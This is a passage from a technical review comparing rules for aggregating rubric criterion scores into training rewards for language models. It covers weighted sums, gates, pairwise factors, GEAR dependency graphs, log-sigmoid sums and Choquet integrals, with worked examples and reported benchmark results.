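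$$u = \sum_i w_i s_i + \sum_{i<j} w_{ij}\, s_i s_j.$$

Each interacting pair needs one extra number, $w_{ij}$. A positive $w_{ij}$ means the two criteria are worth more together, and a negative one means they partly duplicate each other. Larger factors need more numbers. For example, a three-way interaction adds 64 when each attribute has five levels.

In the fever example, let $d$, $a$ and $b$ be the scores for urgent care, temperature and comfort. Suppose each kind of extra advice is worth 1 point on its own and 2 more if the answer also covers urgent care:

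$$u = 4d + a + b + 2da + 2db.$$

Urgent care is essential under the gate, and a complete answer still gets 10 points. One of the three answers below mentions urgent care only vaguely, so the judge gives it 0.4.

| Answer | $d$ | $a$ | $b$ | Weighted sum | Gate | Pairwise factors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief | 1 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Padded | 0 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Vague | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 7.6 | 0 | 5.2 |

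The weighted sum ranks the vague answer first, the padded one second and the brief one last. The gate ranks the brief answer first and gives the other two zero, so a model gets no credit for starting to mention urgent care. Pairwise factors rank the vague answer first, the brief one second and the padded one last. Only raters can judge whether the vague answer should rank above the brief one.

A heavier weight would have the same effect on this ranking. If urgent care were worth 7 points in the weighted sum, the brief answer would score 7, the padded one 6 and the vague one 8.8. A developer should therefore check whether better weights solve the problem before adding interactions.

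Pairwise models can be hard to fit when there are many attributes. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* shows that if improving an attribute never lowers utility, the complexity of optimization problems using these models grows quadratically with the number of attributes instead of exponentially.

### Graphs of dependencies between criteria

Nobody seems to have trained a language model on a GAI utility fitted to raters' choices. The nearest test is GEAR, a method from *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A language model first draws a graph for each rubric, with arrows from "parent" criteria to the criteria that depend on them. For example, credit for using evidence well might depend on the facts being right.

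If the judge gives criterion $i$ a score of $p_i$, GEAR adjusts it to

$$q_i = p_i \prod_{j \in \text{parents of } i} \big[q_j + (1-q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big]$$

and then takes the weighted sum of the adjusted scores. The retention factor $\lambda_{ji}$ is the share of credit that remains when the parent fails completely. Lv and colleagues set it at 0.6 for a weak prerequisite, 0.2 for a strong one and 0 for a condition that decides whether the criterion applies at all.

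With a single parent that has no parents of its own, a criterion contributes

$$w_i p_i\,[\lambda + (1-\lambda)p_j] = \lambda w_i p_i + (1-\lambda) w_i\, p_i p_j,$$

which is a pairwise factor. A retention factor of 1/3 turns the weighted sum in the fever example into exactly the pairwise model in the table. More parents, or parents with parents, produce larger factors. The medical rubrics had about 11 criteria and 11 arrows on average, far fewer than the 55 possible pairs.

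Lv and colleagues trained two language models with each rule and averaged their scores on medical, writing and legal benchmarks:

| Rule | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Same graph with strict gates | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| GEAR | 72.6 | 73.9 |

People also preferred GEAR's answers in 73% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The choice of arrows mattered, since a graph with randomly rearranged arrows did slightly worse than the weighted sum on the medical benchmark. Annotators checked 180 arrows and judged 92% to be valid, though this check could not show how many dependencies were missing.

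Some of the gain is possible without a new formula, because a criterion can itself contain an interaction, as in "uses evidence well, and the evidence is accurate". When the researchers wrote the conditions into the criteria and kept the weighted sum, the average for the two models rose from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for GEAR.

GEAR can only reduce credit or penalties when a parent fails. It cannot represent two criteria that substitute for each other, or help that becomes harmful in a dangerous response. The graph and retention factors come from a language model and the researchers, so the results don't show that raters value the criteria in this way.

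### Sums of log-sigmoid rewards

An earlier proposal keeps the sum but bends each term. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, start with a separate Bradley-Terry reward $r_i$ for each property and a reference reward for a response that is good enough. They combine the properties as

$$u(x,y) = \sum_i \log \sigma\big(r_i(x,y) - r_i^{\text{ref}}(x)\big).$$

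Each sigmoid is the probability that a rater would prefer the response to the reference on that property. Adding the logarithms of these probabilities gives the logarithm of their product. If the judgements are independent, this sum is the log-probability that the response is good on every property, for example, that it is both helpful and harmless.

Suppose one response beats the reference 90% of the time on helpfulness and 90% of the time on harmlessness, while another does so 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Each response's raw rewards, measured from the references, add up to 4.39. The probability of being good on both attributes is 0.81 for the first response and 0.45 for the second, so the transformed reward favours the first, more balanced response.

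Gains on one attribute can only partly make up for losses on another, because each term can rise no higher than zero. A response that beats the reference half the time on helpfulness can gain at most 0.69 from that term, however helpful it becomes, but its losses on harmlessness have no limit.

Wang and colleagues trained models on the HH-RLHF data and compared this rule with weighted sums that used nine different weights. The rule produced more responses that scored above the starting model's median on both properties. It also did better when they picked the best of several responses, so its advantage did not come only from preventing extreme scores in training.

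The method needs a reference value for each property and prompt. Using zero as the reference for every prompt did worse than leaving the rewards untransformed. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, later found a similar problem with rubric scores. In one example, a sigmoid centred on zero pushed 23 of 24 scores almost to 0 or 1, which removed most of the differences between responses.

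The independence assumption is also doubtful if raters show halo effects. If they always judged two properties alike, a response with a 90% chance of being good on each would have a 90% chance of being good on both, rather than the 81% that independence implies. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that separate rewards are not enough to determine such joint probabilities.

### The Choquet integral

Decision analysts often represent interactions with the Choquet integral, a generalisation of the weighted average. Its 2-additive version adds one number per pair of attributes:

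$$C(x) = \sum_i m_i x_i + \sum_{i<j} m_{ij}\min(x_i,x_j).$$

The numbers add up to 1 and are constrained so that improving an attribute never lowers the result. A positive $m_{ij}$ rewards balance between two attributes, and a negative one reduces double credit. With ten attributes, the formula has 54 free numbers, compared with 9 for a weighted average. If every score is 0 or 1, the minimum of two scores equals their product, so the formula is the pairwise-factor model with added constraints.

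*As simple as possible but not simpler in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2019) gives the example of a dean who ranks students by their marks out of 30. Student A has 28 in both mathematics and physics, B has 30 and 26, and C has 26 and 30. The dean prefers A to C and C to B. A weighted average cannot produce this order, because C ranks above B only if physics has more weight than mathematics, and then C also ranks above A. A Choquet integral with weights of 0.3 on mathematics, 0.4 on physics and 0.3 on the lower of the two marks gives A 28, C 27.6 and B 27.2.

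The example rules out a weighted average but not an additive utility. Suppose marks of 26 and 28 are worth 10 and 12 in either subject, and a 30 is worth 12.5 in mathematics and 13 in physics. The totals are then 24 for A, 23 for C and 22.5 for B. Diminishing returns explain the dean's preference for balance without any interaction.

Taking a minimum also requires a common scale, on which a 4 for honesty is as good as a 4 for helpfulness. Ordinary ratings do not guarantee this. Arcidiacono and colleagues apply an extended version to university rankings, so their evidence is not about language-model training.

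### Which forms are additive on some scale

A weighted sum of rewards is additive, and so is a sum of log-sigmoid rewards, although its terms are nonlinear. A reward function that favors responses that are both helpful and harmless therefore doesn't always need an interaction between the two attributes.

A gate is not additive on any scale, because better comfort advice matters only when the response covers urgent care. But a rule that puts every failing response below every passing one, and still ranks the failing responses against each other, can be additive. If all the criteria are pass-or-fail, it is enough to give the essential criterion more weight than all the others combined.

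Pairwise factors are additive on some scale in special cases, such as the earlier example of health and wealth. *On the decomposition of Generalized Additive Independence models* notes that they need not satisfy preferential independence in general. When they don't, no change of scale makes them additive. Likewise, no change of scale makes GEAR additive if a retention factor is 0 and the parent can fail completely.

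The Choquet integral usually isn't additive on any scale either. For example, with two attributes and $m_1 = m_2 = 0.25$, $m_{12} = 0.5$, the outcomes (0,4) and (1,1) are both worth 1, and (1,13) and (4,4) are both worth 4. An additive utility that gave the same ranking would also have to rank (0,13) and (4,1) equally, but they are worth 3.25 and 1.75.

### Evidence that the rule matters little

Qian, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *From Structure to Validity*, found no consistent gain from changing the aggregation rule. They kept the criteria and the judge's verdicts fixed and tested how often each rule picked the preferred response in a pair. A simple weighted sum was right 73.2% of the time with one judge and 73.0% with another. The alternatives scored between 1.7 points lower and 0.3 points higher.

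However, all the rules in this comparison were weighted sums. Some arranged the criteria in a tree, but that is still a weighted sum, because a criterion with 40% of a branch that has half the total weight has a weight of 0.2. The result suggests that moderate changes in weights make little difference, but the comparison did not test gates or interactions. It also used fixed pairs, where a serious training problem may barely show.

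Fan and colleagues trace many ranking errors to the judge's scores. Even if all criteria have equal weights, the average scores for meeting and missing a criterion can differ much more for some criteria than for others. Suppose the difference is 20 points for one criterion and 5 for each of two others. A response that meets only the first then beats one that meets only the other two, by 20 points to 10.

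Making all the gaps equal reduced the share of groups that one judge ranked entirely correctly from 75.3% to 70.3%. Stretching the scores of a criterion with a small gap also magnifies their random errors. Fan and colleagues instead clip extreme scores to a range estimated from each group of responses. If clipping limited every difference to 6 points in the example, the response that meets two criteria would win by 10 to 6.

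This study defines the correct ranking by the number of criteria met, so it cannot show whether people's preferences interact. It does show that the judge's scale can cause an important criterion to be outweighed, even when a sum is the right rule. A developer who sees compensation should check the score gaps before concluding that the criteria interact.

The training results help reconcile these findings with the failures of weighted sums. On prompts from one rubric collection, clipping raised the share of correctly ranked pairs only from 93.4% to 94.0%. When Fan and colleagues trained a model on writing prompts from the same collection, with the same judge, it scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark with clipping and 45.8 without. The figures are not directly comparable because the two sets of prompts differed, but a rule that hardly affects accuracy on pairs can evidently matter a lot in training.

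Results also differ for strict joint requirements, which helped in *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* but did worse than a sum in the GEAR experiments. One likely reason is that the judge in the first study assessed each group of criteria as a whole. The strict gates in the GEAR experiments combined separate verdicts, so one mistake could cancel the credit for several criteria. Where people had confirmed that credit was due, strict gates preserved 23% of it and GEAR preserved 65%. The outcome measures also differ, since the GEAR benchmarks did not measure appropriateness separately.

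### Questions raters must answer

Each form requires different information from raters:

| Form | Questions for raters |
|---|---|
| Weighted sum | Which response is better when each has a different advantage? |
| Gate | Which failures can nothing else make up for, and what counts as a pass? |
| Pairwise factors | How much is a change in one attribute worth at each level of the other? |
| Dependency graph | How much is this criterion still worth if that one fails? |
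| Log-sigmoid sum | Is the response better than the reference on each property? |
| Choquet integral | Is a balanced response better than an uneven one, and which levels of different attributes are equally good? |

The earlier test with edited pairs can also distinguish several of these forms. In the fever example, raters could compare two answers that both omit urgent care, where only one explains how to measure a temperature, and then repeat the comparison with answers that both cover urgent care. If they have no preference in the first case and a clear one in the second, a gate fits. If their preference is equally strong in both cases, a weighted sum fits.

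With the pairwise utilities above, temperature advice is worth 1 point in the first case and 3 in the second, so raters would choose the better answer 73% of the time in the first and 95% in the second. The ratio of the log-odds, 1/3, is GEAR's retention factor. Comfort advice only has to be the same in both answers, but if a question also varies urgent care, comfort advice is in the conditioning set, so Braziunas and Boutilier would fix it at its reference level.

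Developers can also fit weighted sums and Choquet integrals to choices between complete options. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) does this, using minimax regret to choose each question. The method requires a formula that is linear in its unknown numbers, and pairwise factors meet this requirement if the attribute scores are known. It doesn't assume that attributes are independent, and Benabbou and colleagues argue that complete options are easier to compare than partial ones. On route-planning problems with seven objectives, it needed at most 25 comparisons. But as in the car-rental simulations, the aim was only to recommend one good option, so a reward model would probably need many more comparisons.
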